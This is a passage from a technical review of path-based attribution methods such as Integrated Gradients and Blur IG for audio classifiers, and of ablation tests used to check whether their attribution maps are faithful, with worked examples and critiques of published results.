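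The axioms give a good argument for a straight line once the features are chosen, but they don't help choose the features. Converting natural logarithms to decibels is only a change of units, but taking the logarithm is not. The axioms therefore permit a straight line in either waveform samples or log energies, and these are different paths.

### What the straight line sounds like

From a silent waveform, the straight line is a volume fade. Halfway along, every sample has half its final value, which is 6 decibels below full level. If the features are log energies and silence is at −100 decibels, a cell that ends at 0 decibels is at −50 halfway along. The table follows this loud cell and a quiet one that ends at −60:

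| $\alpha$ | Waveform path: loud, quiet | Log-energy path: loud, quiet |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | −34, −94 dB | −98, −99 dB |
| 0.1 | −20, −80 dB | −90, −96 dB |
| 0.5 | −6, −66 dB | −50, −80 dB |
| 1 | 0, −60 dB | 0, −60 dB |

Dumpis and Virtanen used 50 steps on the waveform. If these are evenly spaced, the first is at $\alpha = 0.02$, where the clip is already at −34 decibels. One step therefore covers the lowest 66 decibels, and the other 49 cover the top 34.

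The approximation can fail badly as a result. Suppose a classifier's "dog" score rises from 0 to 1 as the bark goes from −60 to −40 decibels, and then stays at 1. On the waveform path, the rise happens between $\alpha = 0.001$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, before the first of the 50 points. Every computed gradient is zero and the map is blank, although the attributions should add up to 1. Placing ten points in the rise would take about 1,100 equal steps. On the log-energy path, the rise lies between 0.4 and 0.6, so 50 steps place about ten points in it.

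This error would show up in the completeness gap. Spacing the points evenly in decibels, and weighting each gradient by the interval of $\alpha$ it covers, would reduce the error with fewer than 1,100 steps. The exact attributions stay the same because the path doesn't change.

Using more integration steps doesn't always make the attributions more accurate. Some systems scale every clip to the same loudness before scoring it. If this scaling is part of the model being explained, every point on the path from silence to the clip gives the same output except silence itself, where the score jumps. The approximate attributions then add up to 0 however many steps there are, even if the clip scores 0.95 and silence scores 0.01. Lerma and Lucas prove completeness only for functions with a limit on how fast the output can change, and a jump violates this condition. Computing the attributions for the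 already scaled waveform avoids the problem.

Their proof also requires that the gradients exist almost everywhere on the path. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give $\max(u,v)$ as an example where this fails. On the straight line from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, $u$ and $v$ are always equal, so neither partial derivative exists and the numbers a program returns depend on its rule for ties. A steady tone fading in from silence can cause such ties in a layer that takes the maximum over neighbouring frames, because the frames are nearly identical.

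The straight line in log energy also generally passes through less familiar inputs than the straight line in the waveform. Fading the waveform lowers the recording's volume, which makes it unusual only when even the room noise has nearly vanished. The log-energy path also compresses the recording's dynamic range. The loud cell is 60 decibels above the quiet one in the finished clip but only 30 above it at the midpoint. A network trained on ordinary recordings may respond erratically to such inputs, and their gradients count as much as any others.

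The waveform and log-spectrogram paths differ more when the baseline is another recording. A straight line between two waveforms is a cross-fade, with both clips clearly audible halfway. On a straight line between two log spectrograms, if a loud bark at 0 decibels in one clip coincides with near-silence at −80 decibels in the other, the level at the midpoint is −40 decibels, so the bark may be inaudible for much of the path.

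### Blur IG: from a blurred spectrogram to a sharp one

Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan (2020), in *Attribution in Scale and Space*, replace the fade with gradual sharpening. They call the method Blur IG and tested it on photographs, retinal images and sound. For a log-mel spectrogram $S$, let $L_s$ be the same spectrogram after blurring at scale $s$:

$$L_s[t,b] = \sum_{m,n} \frac{1}{\pi s}\, e^{-(m^2+n^2)/s}\; S[t-m,\,b-n]$$

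Each cell becomes a weighted average of its neighbourhood, with weights from a Gaussian bell curve that widens as $s$ grows. The attribution is

$$\mathrm{BlurIG}[t,b] = \int_{s=\infty}^{0} \frac{\partial F(L_s)}{\partial L_s[t,b]}\;\frac{\partial L_s[t,b]}{\partial s}\; ds$$

In practice, a program does the following:

1. It blurs the spectrogram at a series of scales, up to a maximum $s_{\max}$.
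2. At each scale, it computes the gradient of the score for every cell.
3. It multiplies each gradient by the cell's change between that scale and the next sharper one.
4. It adds up these products from the most blurred version to the original.

Blur IG, like a blurred baseline, tends to give larger scores to cells that differ from their surroundings, and Xu and colleagues themselves describe a bias towards shape. In audio, the onset of a bark should therefore get larger scores than a broad, steady hiss.

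The argument for using blur rests on an axiom called causality. As the blur increases, a local peak must not rise and a local trough must not sink, so features can only disappear. A theorem from image processing shows that, under a few further conditions, only Gaussian blurring satisfies this axiom. Fading an image to black violates it because dark spots get darker, although no new peaks appear. A path from a noise image can even create new peaks, which may then show up on the map as features the input never had.

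The axiom constrains the image rather than the classifier's response, and a blurred spectrogram can still resemble some other sound. A further condition requires the blur to treat both axes alike, which suits the height and width of a photograph but fits the time and frequency axes of a spectrogram poorly. In a spectrogram with a frame every 10 milliseconds, the blur treats 10 milliseconds as equivalent to one mel band. If the frames were 20 milliseconds apart, the same formula would blur twice as far in time but no further in frequency.

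Blur IG's path starts at the most blurred version of the clip, which serves as a baseline even though the method is also advertised as not needing one. By completeness, the attributions add up to the clip's score minus the blurred version's score. Xu and colleagues ask for an $s_{\max}$ large enough to leave no information in the image, but the blurred version needn't be neutral. In the two-band example, blurring $(1,2)$ until both bands are equal gives $(1.5, 1.5)$, which has an output of 2.25, higher than the clip's 2. The attributions are −0.875 for the low band and 0.625 for the high band, with a total of −0.25.

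The endpoint of the blurring also depends on how the program handles the spectrogram's edges. If it mirrors the cells at the edge, extreme blurring ends at the clip's mean level. If it pads the spectrogram with zeros, the blurring ends at zero, which is 51 decibels above silence after the normalisation used for the Audio Spectrogram Transformer. Users of Blur IG therefore don't have to choose a baseline recording, but the clip, the edge handling and $s_{\max}$ still determine a baseline.

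### Violins in Blur IG

The audio case in *Attribution in Scale and Space* used a convolutional network trained on AudioSet. Its inputs were 960-millisecond log-mel spectrograms of 96 frames by 64 bands, and the sounds came from Freesound.

As the blur increased on one violin recording, the network's top label changed from violin to synthesizer, then to singing bowl, sine wave and finally silence. A plot for seven violin recordings shows a similar sequence without the synthesizer. Xu and colleagues regard this as a sign of a natural path, since a synthesizer and a singing bowl sound smoother than a violin. That is reasonable, but the sequence also shows that blurring can create evidence for sounds that are not in the recording. The network classifies the fully blurred violin as silence, so Blur IG had much the same starting point here as IG with a silent baseline.

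The violin recording also had the label "Music", and the maps for the two labels differed, although Xu and colleagues had expected them to match. For "Violin", the upper half of the frequency bands had a positive sum and the lower half a negative one, in a ratio of about 19:−1. For "Music", the signs were reversed, and the ratio was about −33:1. Xu and colleagues conclude that the network relies on lower frequencies for "Music" than for "Violin".

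The second ratio is hard to reconcile with completeness. If the negative part is 33 times as large as the positive part, the total is negative, and the recording should score lower for "Music" than its blurred version. Yet the network labels the recording as music and the blurred version as silence. The ratio may be misprinted, or the approximation may have been poor.

The evidence is thin. The two ratios come from a single recording and the combined plots from seven, all of violins. Xu and colleagues ran no ablation on the audio, such as filtering out the high frequencies to see whether "Violin" disappeared and "Music" stayed.

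Their larger tests used photographs. For 50 images from each of 100 classes, they recorded the last wrong label the network gave before it settled on the correct one, and measured how far apart the two labels were in WordNet, a tree of word meanings. The average distance was 8.59 for Blur IG and 9.17 for IG with a noise baseline. This supports the claim that Blur IG follows a more natural path, but the difference is small, and nobody has repeated the test with AudioSet's tree of sound labels.

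### Guided IG: a path that depends on the model

The straight-line and blur paths don't depend on the classifier. Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021), in *Guided Integrated Gradients*, argue that this makes maps noisy. At many points on the straight line, the gradients of individual pixels are large even though the score is hardly changing. Two irrelevant pixels may get attributions of 5 and −5, for example, which cancel in the total but still appear on the map. Gradients along the path also tend to be similar, so these errors build up instead of averaging out.

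An ideal path would minimise the sum of the absolute contributions, but finding it would require knowing the network's output everywhere, so Guided IG approximates it step by step. At each step, it computes all gradients, selects the 10% of features with the smallest absolute gradients among those that haven't reached their input values, and moves only these. The path ends when every feature has reached its input value. Completeness still holds, but the steps for one clip can't run in parallel, because each depends on the gradients before it.

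In the two-band example, both gradients are zero at $(0,0)$. If the low band moves first, even slightly, its gradient stays at zero while the high band's grows, so the low band keeps moving until it reaches its input value and the high band gets the whole output of 2. If the high band moves first, the low band gets the whole output instead. A rounding error can therefore decide which of two pieces of evidence appears on the map when they affect the output only in combination.

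Kapishnikov and colleagues' method can limit such detours with anchors, points on the straight line that the guided path must pass through. With one anchor at the midpoint, $(0.5, 1)$, the two possible answers become $(1, 1)$ and $(1.5, 0.5)$, which are much closer together. Adding more anchors brings the result closer to that of IG, but also brings back more of IG's noise.

The method was tested on images. In a spectrogram, the intermediate inputs would be a patchwork, with some cells at their final level and others still silent. These inputs resemble the partly masked clips of García-Peguinho and colleagues more than they resemble a fade, and they could produce the same unexpected evidence. Anchors should help here too, since they keep the path near the straight line.

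Researchers don't agree that the path should follow small gradients first. *Path Choice Matters for Clear Attribution in Path Methods* (2024) proposes nearly the opposite, a path that follows the largest gradients so that the attributions concentrate on a few pixels. Both rules aim to produce cleaner attribution maps, but a clean map can still describe the model incorrectly.

### Singular values are not acoustic frequencies

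The method that Kim, Lim and colleagues call Spectral Integrated Gradients chooses its path from the input and the baseline alone. It applies singular value decomposition to the difference between them:

$$x - x' = \sum_i \sigma_i\, p_i\, q_i^{\top}, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge 0$$

For a spectrogram, $p_i$ would be a frequency profile, $q_i$ a curve over time and $\sigma_i$ the size of the component. The word "spectral" refers to this series of sizes, not to pitch. A large component can contain high frequencies, low ones or both. Kim and colleagues also state that the decomposition sorts by energy rather than frequency, and that it is only an empirical observation that large components tend to show coarse structure in photographs.

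The path brings in large components before small ones. Component $i$ grows steadily from 0 to its full size between the stages

$$s_i = (1-\omega)\Big(1 - \frac{\sigma_i}{\sigma_1}\Big) \quad\text{and}\quad e_i = s_i + \omega$$

where $\omega$ sets how much the components overlap. Kim and colleagues use $\omega = 0.4$, and at $\omega = 1$ the path is the straight line of IG.

The order in which components enter may suit sound less well than photographs. In an invented clip of 1,001 frames and 64 bands, a steady background sits 40 decibels above the floor, and a bark adds 60 decibels in 20 bands for 100 frames. The clip's difference from silence has two components, with singular values of about 10,740 and 1,990. The first is mostly background, because the background fills the whole clip, and it starts growing immediately. The second is needed to give the bark its proper outline, but it starts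 only at $\alpha = 0.49$ and is complete at 0.89. If the classifier relies on the background, this path might give the background credit that a straight-line path would split between the background and the bark.

Kim and colleagues' main tests are on photographs, with a small pilot on text and none on sound. In the pilot, the method came close to plain IG only when $\omega$ was large, so putting large components first seems to help mainly with images. On ImageNet, the DiffID scores (higher is better) were:

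| Method | Starting image | ResNet18 | VGG16 | InceptionV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | Black | 0.159 | 0.240 | 0.192 |
| Guided IG | Black | 0.251 | 0.281 | 0.303 |
| Blur IG | Blurred | 0.312 | 0.326 | 0.347 |
| Spectral IG | Black | 0.342 | 0.374 | 0.378 |

Spectral IG took 16% longer than IG and did not always score highest. On pictures of pets with ResNet18, it scored 0.521 and Blur IG scored 0.546. Kim and colleagues caution that the mathematical argument for their path doesn't guarantee faithfulness.

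Blur IG differs from IG in its starting image as well as its path, so the table exaggerates the blur path's effect. In Kim and colleagues' baseline comparison, plain IG from a blurred image already scored 0.304 with ResNet18. Most of Blur IG's lead over IG on that network may therefore come from its starting image rather than its path. An audio study could separate the two effects by giving plain IG the fully blurred spectrogram as its baseline and comparing the resulting map with Blur IG's.

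## Testing highlighted regions by removing them

Suppose IG gives its highest attribution to the two seconds around the bark in the kitchen clip. To check this by ablation, we replace those two seconds with silence, run the classifier again and compare the "dog" scores. If the score falls from 0.95 to 0.20, the classifier needed something in those two seconds. If the score hardly changes, either the map is wrong or the rest of the clip also contains enough evidence for a dog.

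A single drop in the model's score is hard to judge, because removing any two seconds of audio might lower it. Useful tests therefore remove many regions in a set order, or one region from each of many clips, and compare the effect with that of removing other regions.

### Deletion and insertion curves

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, defined two such tests for images, and both carry over to sound. Divide the clip into $K$ regions and rank them by attribution. Let $x_{-k}$ be the clip with fill in place of the top $k$ regions, and let $x_{+k}$ be the reverse, a clip of fill with only the top $k$ regions restored. The deletion curve plots $F(x_{-k})$ as $k$ grows, and the insertion curve plots $F(x_{+k})$. The usual summary is the area under each curve:

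$$\mathrm{Del} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{F(x_{-(k-1)}) + F(x_{-k})}{2}, \qquad \mathrm{Ins} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{F(x_{+(k-1)}) + F(x_{+k})}{2}$$

A good ranking has a small deletion area and a large insertion area. Here are invented "dog" scores for the kitchen clip in five segments of two seconds:

| Segments removed or restored | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
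| Deletion, IG order | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| Deletion, random order | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.52 |
| Insertion, IG order | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.82 |

Both tests use only the order of the attributions, so two maps that rank the segments in the same order get the same areas, even if one gives the bark 0.90 of the total and the other gives it 0.30.

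Petsiuk and colleagues wanted a test that did not depend on human labels. If a network recognises cars by the road under them, a map that highlights the road is correct, but comparing the map with a box drawn around the car would penalise it. The same problem arises in audio if a classifier recognises dogs by a background hum.

They used a different fill for each test. They chose a constant value for deletion because a good classifier can often reconstruct a small blurred patch from its surroundings. They started from a blurred image for insertion because an oval patch on a plain background can look like a balloon. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues that the ranking of attribution methods in both tests is highly sensitive to the fill, and García-Peguinho and colleagues found no neutral fill for audio classifiers.

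### Necessity and sufficiency

Some systems give a yes-or-no answer, so the natural question is whether the answer changes. Khalooei and Sabokrou (2026), in *Does Location Matter?*, measure this with two probabilities from Judea Pearl's work on causation. Let $C$ be the system's answer to whether a sound is present:

$$\mathrm{PN} = P\big(C(x \text{ without } R) = \text{no} \mid C(x) = \text{yes}\big)$$

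$$\mathrm{PS} = P\big(C(x \text{ with } R) = \text{yes} \mid C(x) = \text{no}\big)$$

The test for necessity (PN) removes the region $R$ from a clip that contains the sound. The test for sufficiency (PS) mixes $R$, now a recording of the sound, into a clip that lacks it. A stricter sufficiency test keeps only the region and replaces everything else with fill, as the insertion test does in its first step.

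A region can pass a test of sufficiency and fail a test of necessity, or the reverse. If a clip has two barks and either is enough for the label, neither is necessary. If a classifier recognises a reversing alarm only by a beep followed by a gap, both parts are necessary, so neither is sufficient alone.

Necessity also gives the deletion area a concrete meaning. When regions are removed in ranked order, $R^*$ is the fraction removed by the time the answer changes to "no". If "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0, the area under the deletion curve is $R^*$. With a threshold of 0.5 in the table above, $R^*$ is 0.2 in IG order and 0.6 in random order. Khalooei and Sabokrou show that the average area over many clips is therefore the average fraction that must be removed before the answer changes, provided that a "no" never turns back into a "yes" as more sound is removed. Such reversals almost never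 happened in their experiments, although the probability of "yes" rose at some point during the removal for 90% of one model's answers.

### Frequency bands and retraining

Researchers can remove stretches of time to test when the evidence occurs, or frequency bands to test which frequencies contain it. If there are only a few bands, they can remove each one separately and check whether removing the bands with the largest attributions changes the model's output the most.

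Retraining answers a different question. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, object that a network has never seen inputs with pieces missing, so its score may fall because the input is strange rather than because information is gone. Their procedure is called ROAR (remove and retrain):

1. Compute attributions for every training and test input.
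2. Replace the top $t$ percent of features in every input with a constant, here the mean colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training set.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test set, and average over five training runs.

On ImageNet photographs, the network's normal accuracy was 76.68%. Randomly removing 90% of the pixels reduced it to 0.5% without retraining, but only to 63.53% with retraining. The difference suggests that most of the original network's drop in accuracy came from inputs unlike its training data rather than from lost information. Hooker and colleagues also built artificial data in which only 4 of 16 features were informative, and removed the 12 uninformative ones first, the worst possible order. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, which made this ranking look good, but with retraining it began to fall only after all 12 were gone.

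In tests on photographs, with a black baseline and 25 integration steps, IG did no better than a random ranking. This is a serious result, though it may not hold for audio, other baselines or other step counts.

The retrained network can use features that the original ignored, as in Bardhan and colleagues' particle physics study, so its accuracy may stay high even when the map correctly identified the features the original used. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) warns against ranking attribution methods by ROAR scores alone.

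| Test | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Deletion curve | How quickly does the score fall without the top-ranked regions? |
| Insertion curve | How few of the top-ranked regions restore the score? |
| Necessity | Does the answer change without this region? |
| Sufficiency | Does this region produce the answer? |
| Removal of each band or segment | Do larger attributions go with larger changes in output? |
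| Removal and retraining | Can a new model learn the task from what is left? |

### Controls for size and loudness

The simplest control is to remove random regions of the same size. *Patient-level validation of a foundation-model pipeline for pediatric lung sounds* (2026) makes this comparison on two classification tasks. For one task, the deletion area was 0.605 when regions were removed in attribution order and 0.719 when they were removed in random order. For the other, the areas were 0.507 and 0.688. An area of 0.605 would be hard to interpret alone, but the gap of 0.114 shows that the ranking contained information about the model. The attributions in these checks appear to come from occlusion. The study's IG maps concentrated on single patches.

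Random regions should also match the shape of the highlighted one. Silencing a hundred scattered 10-millisecond frames removes as much audio as silencing one continuous second, but it also breaks up the rest of the clip.

It is best to draw many random regions per clip. If $D$ is the drop in score from the highlighted region and $D_1, \dots, D_J$ are the drops from $J$ random ones, then

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of } D_j \ge D}{J + 1}$$

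is the chance of ranking this high if the highlighted region were no more important than a random one. With 19 random regions, a highlighted region that beats them all has $p = 0.05$.

In audio, a control region should match the highlighted region in energy as well as size, because silencing a loud second changes the recording far more than silencing a quiet one. IG with a silent baseline favours loud regions through the factor $(x_i - x_i')$, so removing its top-ranked regions may change the model's output more than removing random ones just because the top-ranked ones are louder. If the highlighted region is a bark, a fairer control would be a slammed door of equal length and energy. When the clip has no such sound, one can combine several quieter seconds to match the energy, but this removes more time, so it should be used alongside the equal-size control.

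Another control is to rank all regions by loudness alone. This is easy to run and quite strict, because no other choice of the same number of samples removes more energy. If IG doesn't outperform this control, ranking the regions by loudness would have worked just as well.

### Removing samples from spoken digits

The loudness ranking appears in an early audio experiment on LRP rather than IG. Becker, Ackermann and colleagues (2018), in *Interpreting and Explaining Deep Neural Networks for Classification of Audio Signals*, trained a network to recognise spoken digits from waveforms. The data, AudioMNIST, had 30,000 recordings by 60 speakers, and each input to the network was 8,000 samples long. They set selected samples to zero and measured the accuracy again, without retraining:

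| Samples set to zero | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 92.53% |
| 1%, at random | 92% |
| 1%, largest amplitude | 85% |
| 1%, highest LRP relevance | 77% |

Compared with the random control alone, LRP seems to have an advantage of 15 percentage points. The amplitude ranking achieves 7 of these without using any information about the network, so only the remaining 8 are evidence specific to LRP. These 8 can't be due to removing more energy, because the amplitude ranking already removes the most energy possible.

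The test still doesn't show which features of the audio the network uses. Setting a sample near a peak to zero creates a click, and these clicks may cause some of the accuracy loss. Zeros scattered at random mostly preserve the waveform's outline, and in a second task, telling male from female speakers, accuracy began to fall only when 60% of the signal had been set to zero.

Becker and colleagues got a more specific result with a spectrogram network for the same speaker task. The LRP maps suggested that this network used the fundamental frequency of the voice and the harmonics just above it, so they stretched or compressed the frequency axis to give male voices roughly the pitch of female ones and vice versa. Accuracy fell to 20.3%, with a standard deviation of 12.6 points. Damage alone would push a two-way classifier towards 50%, but this network labelled most voices as the opposite sex,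 as expected if it relied on those frequencies.

*Interpreting End-to-End Deep Learning Models for Speech Source Localization* (2024) repeats the comparison of the three rankings on networks that estimate a speaker's location. The location error grew faster when samples were removed by the LRP ranking than by the other two, until the amplitude ranking caught up at about 60% of samples removed. The same test could be run with IG, but these two results are evidence for LRP only.

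### Frequency bands in machine sounds

Buck and colleagues ran the most direct test of IG on sound, comparing four attribution methods on a detector of faulty machines. The data covered 14 machine types, each with 1,000 training recordings, all of normal operation, and 200 test recordings. The detector turns a spectrogram into a vector and bases its anomaly score on the distance between this vector and those of normal recordings.

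Buck and colleagues divided the range from 0 to 8,000 Hz into five bands of 1,600 Hz. In one experiment they set a band to zero in all recordings, retrained the detector and measured its AUC, the probability that a faulty recording scores higher than a normal one. The development and evaluation sets contain different machine types:

| Band removed | AUC, development set | AUC, evaluation set |
|---|---|---|
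| None | 73.5% | 72.0% |
| 0–1,600 Hz | 63.0% | 67.5% |
| 1,600–3,200 Hz | 68.0% | 68.9% |
| 3,200–4,800 Hz | 71.0% | 70.9% |
| 4,800–6,400 Hz | 70.9% | 66.9% |
| 6,400–8,000 Hz | 76.8% | 69.0% |

The lowest band matters most on the development set, which fits machines whose rotation and vibration produce mainly low frequencies. Removing the highest band improved detection on that set but worsened it on the evaluation set. The valve detector did much better without the band from 1,600 to 3,200 Hz, while removing the lowest band hurt the fan and bearing detectors most.

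Another experiment tested the attribution maps. For each recording, Buck and colleagues averaged the attributions within each band, after making them non-negative and scaling them to add up to one. They then set one band at a time to zero and recorded the change in the anomaly score:

$$\Delta\mathrm{Pred} = |\mathrm{Pred}_{\text{original}} - \mathrm{Pred}_{\text{masked}}|$$

The overview of their framework also mentions retraining at this point, but the definition of $\Delta\mathrm{Pred}$ describes only masking the input. Masking without retraining is appropriate for testing a map because it examines the network that the map is meant to explain. The retraining experiment measures how useful each band is for the task, but a network can rely on a band that worsens its performance. For valves, a faithful map should still highlight the band from 1,600 to 3,200 Hz if the original detector used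 it, even though detection improves without it. Buck and colleagues instead say that a reliable method should play down such bands.

They compared the two orderings with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the orders match and −1 if one is the reverse of the other:

$$\rho_s = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of item $i$, and $n$ is the number of items. An invented recording shows the calculation:

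| Band | Mean attribution (rank) | $\Delta\mathrm{Pred}$ (rank) | $d^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,600 Hz | 0.40 (1) | 0.30 (1) | 0 |
| 1,600–3,200 Hz | 0.25 (2) | 0.05 (4) | 4 |
| 3,200–4,800 Hz | 0.15 (3) | 0.12 (2) | 1 |
| 4,800–6,400 Hz | 0.12 (4) | 0.08 (3) | 1 |
| 6,400–8,000 Hz | 0.08 (5) | 0.02 (5) | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 6, so $\rho_s = 1 - 36/120 = 0.7$. Although this correlation is high, 28 of the 120 possible orders of five bands have a correlation at least this far from zero, which gives a two-tailed p-value of 0.23. With five bands, only a perfect match or a perfect reversal reaches the 0.05 level on a single recording, so any useful conclusion has to come from many recordings.

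These are the correlations for each machine:

| Machine | IG | Occlusion | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandsaw | 0.503 | 0.690 | 0.640 | 0.090 |
| Bearing | 0.424 | 0.889 | −0.054 | 0.311 |
| Fan | 0.389 | 0.976 | 0.239 | 0.292 |
| Gearbox | 0.518 | 0.595 | 0.418 | 0.332 |
| Grinder | 0.949 | 0.827 | 0.577 | 0.383 |
| Shaker | 0.449 | 0.974 | 0.579 | 0.371 |
| Slider | 0.474 | 0.943 | 0.781 | 0.502 |
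| Toy car | 0.480 | 0.878 | 0.922 | 0.225 |
| Toy drone | 0.381 | 0.529 | 0.788 | 0.341 |
| Toy N-scale train | 0.595 | 0.639 | −0.154 | 0.680 |
| Toy tank | 0.592 | 0.921 | 0.898 | 0.249 |
| Toy train | 0.380 | 0.961 | −0.253 | 0.509 |
| Vacuum | 0.367 | 0.968 | 0.605 | 0.320 |
| Valve | 0.353 | 0.726 | 0.209 | 0.751 |
| Overall | 0.530 | 0.884 | 0.536 | 0.400 |

IG's mean correlation depends heavily on the grinder. Buck and colleagues averaged the correlations after Fisher's transformation, $z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho}$, which gives extra weight to values near 1. The grinder's 0.949 becomes 1.82, while the other 13 machines lie between 0.37 and 0.69. Without the grinder, IG's mean drops from 0.530 to about 0.46, whereas Grad-CAM's stays at 0.53. However, IG was far more consistent, with a positive correlation for every machine, while Grad-CAM's correlations ranged from −0.253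 to 0.922.

Some of the p-values can't be right. Every machine has 200 test recordings, so a larger correlation should always have a smaller p-value. Yet SmoothGrad's correlation of 0.090 for the bandsaw has a p-value of 0.000, while its correlation of 0.751 for the valve has a p-value of 0.542. Similarly, IG's correlation of 0.595 for the N-scale train has a p-value of 0.861, while its correlation of 0.353 for the valve has a p-value of 0.000. The paper also doesn't make clear whether each correlation compares five bands within a recording or many recordings at once. The correlations may still be correct, but the p-values can't be used to judge them.

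Buck and colleagues concede that occlusion leads because the test removes bands in nearly the same way that occlusion removes patches. The comparison is therefore fairer among the other three methods.

The test doesn't include a ranking of the bands by energy for comparison. Buck and colleagues note that all four methods concentrated on low and middle frequencies, which are usually the loudest. Zeroing a loud band also changes the input most, so loudness alone could produce a positive correlation between attribution and $\Delta\mathrm{Pred}$. Until someone computes the same correlation for energy, we can't conclude that IG's 0.46 or 0.53 comes from information about the model. The test also doesn't distinguish bands that raise the anomaly score from bands that lower it, because both attribution and $\Delta\mathrm{Pred}$ are non-negative.

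### Speech classifiers and speech recognisers

IG ranked best in one study of speech and near the bottom in another. Mancini and colleagues compared six gradient-based methods on their Parkinson's detector, using recordings of 50 patients and 50 healthy speakers. One measure, average increase, is the share of recordings for which the detector becomes more confident when it receives only the highlighted part. IG scored highest at 78.8%, compared with 65.0% to 76.6% for the other methods. IG also had the smallest average loss of confidence on the highlighted part, at 1.2 compared with 1.6 to 5.2 for the others.

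Results varied widely across the ten folds, with a standard deviation of 6.6 points for IG's average increase, and Mancini and colleagues call the methods comparable overall. Since all methods were tested on the same folds, the differences between methods within each fold would be more informative than these spreads.

The maps also keep very little sound, which is another reason for caution. IG's normalised maps had a mean of 0.008. If the same maps served as masks, they reduced the average spectrogram value to less than a hundredth of its original size, a drop of about 42 decibels. The detector became more confident on this faint input in 79% of cases, which is strange. The highlighted part may contain all the evidence, but nearly silent input could also push the detector towards one of its two answers. Random masks with the same mean would separate these explanations, but the study reports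 none.

Speech recognition needs a different output because it produces a sequence of words. Ranjan, Grover and colleagues (2026), in *Listening with Attention*, use the log-probability of each word or word piece, given the pieces before it. They tested eight methods on OpenAI's speech recogniser, Whisper-large-v3, and NVIDIA's Canary-Qwen-2.5B. Their own method, LEAF-X, traces the models' attention weights from each word back to the audio and counts attention more heavily when it is concentrated on a few frames.

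Besides deletion, they measured infidelity, which tests the size of the attributions as well as their order:

$$\mathrm{INF} = \mathbb{E}_\delta\Big[\big(\delta^\top s - (f(x) - f(x-\delta))\big)^2\Big]$$

For a random disturbance $\delta$, the attributions $s$ predict a change of $\delta^\top s$ in the output $f$, and infidelity is the mean squared error of this prediction. In both tests, lower is better:

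| Method | Deletion, Whisper | Deletion, Canary | Infidelity, Whisper | Infidelity, Canary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| IG | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Occlusion of time segments | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Raw attention weights | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| LEAF-X | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.47 |

IG ranked sixth of the eight methods on both systems. The difference between IG and occlusion is about as large as the run-to-run standard deviation of 0.03 to 0.08, so it may be due to chance. The difference between IG and LEAF-X is much larger.

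It is hard to tell how much this reveals about IG. Ranjan and colleagues don't state IG's baseline, so readers can't tell whether a different one would have closed the gap. They also report no random or loudness ranking, so 0.65 could be far better than chance or close to it. The scale is unclear too, because they normalised all values to between 0 and 1 without giving the original ones. Their deletion formula measures the drop in log-probability, which should be larger for a better ranking, yet they treat lower values as better. The normalisation may have reversed the scale.

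The full version of LEAF-X also weights each layer by how much disabling its attention to the audio lowers the word's probability. This weighting already uses ablation, which may help LEAF-X in an ablation test, as it helped occlusion with the machine sounds.

### Located windows and random windows

Khalooei and Sabokrou's audit shows how much a matched control can change a conclusion. An audio-language model answers questions about a recording in words, and it sometimes claims to hear sounds that aren't there. They asked three such models whether a given sound was present and tested the "yes" answers in four steps:

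1. Slide a window of two or four seconds along the clip. CLAP, a separate model that measures how well a sound matches a text, picks the window that best fits a phrase such as "a sound of laughter".
2. Turn this window down by 40 or 100 decibels, with short fades at its edges, and leave the rest of the clip alone.
3. Ask the question again.
4. Repeat this with a random window of the same length.

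In one clip with laughter, removing the located window lowered the probability of "yes" from 0.905 to 0.133, while a random window didn't change the answer. Over all correct "yes" answers, in the stronger of two reported settings, the models changed their answers this often:

| Model | Located window | Random window |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 3.3% | 2.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 7.4% | 3.9% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 62.5% | 41.5% |

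Removing a random window produces two thirds of the 62.5% effect for Audio Flamingo 3, so the 62.5% alone is not strong evidence that the model depends on the located sound. But the control is conservative, because a random four-second window in a ten-second clip often includes part of the located one. If both windows are equally likely to start anywhere, they overlap by about half their length on average.

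The amount of audio removed also complicates the comparison with a completely silent clip. On Qwen2-Audio, silencing the whole clip separated false claims from correct ones better than removing the best window did, with AUCs of 0.721 and 0.613, but it removed ten seconds of audio rather than two or four. Using only random windows, Khalooei and Sabokrou fitted a line that predicts the fall in the probability of "yes" from the share of the clip removed. For a fully silent clip, the line predicts a fall of 0.067, and the actual fall was 0.071. Located four-second windows had a larger effect than random windows of the same length, 0.041 against 0.016 on Qwen2-Audio and 0.393 against 0.233 on Audio Flamingo 3. This is good evidence that location matters. The fitted line is weaker evidence for their claim that duration explains the silent clip's higher AUC, because an average fall doesn't measure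 how well the falls separate true claims from false ones.

The small effects on Qwen2-Audio could mean that CLAP chose the wrong window or that the model didn't need the sound. To find out, Khalooei and Sabokrou mixed sounds into clips at known positions and kept 608 mixtures that the model recognised. Removing the audio at the true position changed 16.8% of the answers, compared with 10.5% for CLAP's window and 3.1% for a random window, so CLAP's errors explain only part of the weak result. Much of the cause is the model's tendency to answer "yes" even without audio. When asked the question with no recording, Qwen2-Audio gave "yes" an average probability of about 0.93, and an ablation test can't show a large effect if the model would have given the same answer without hearing anything.

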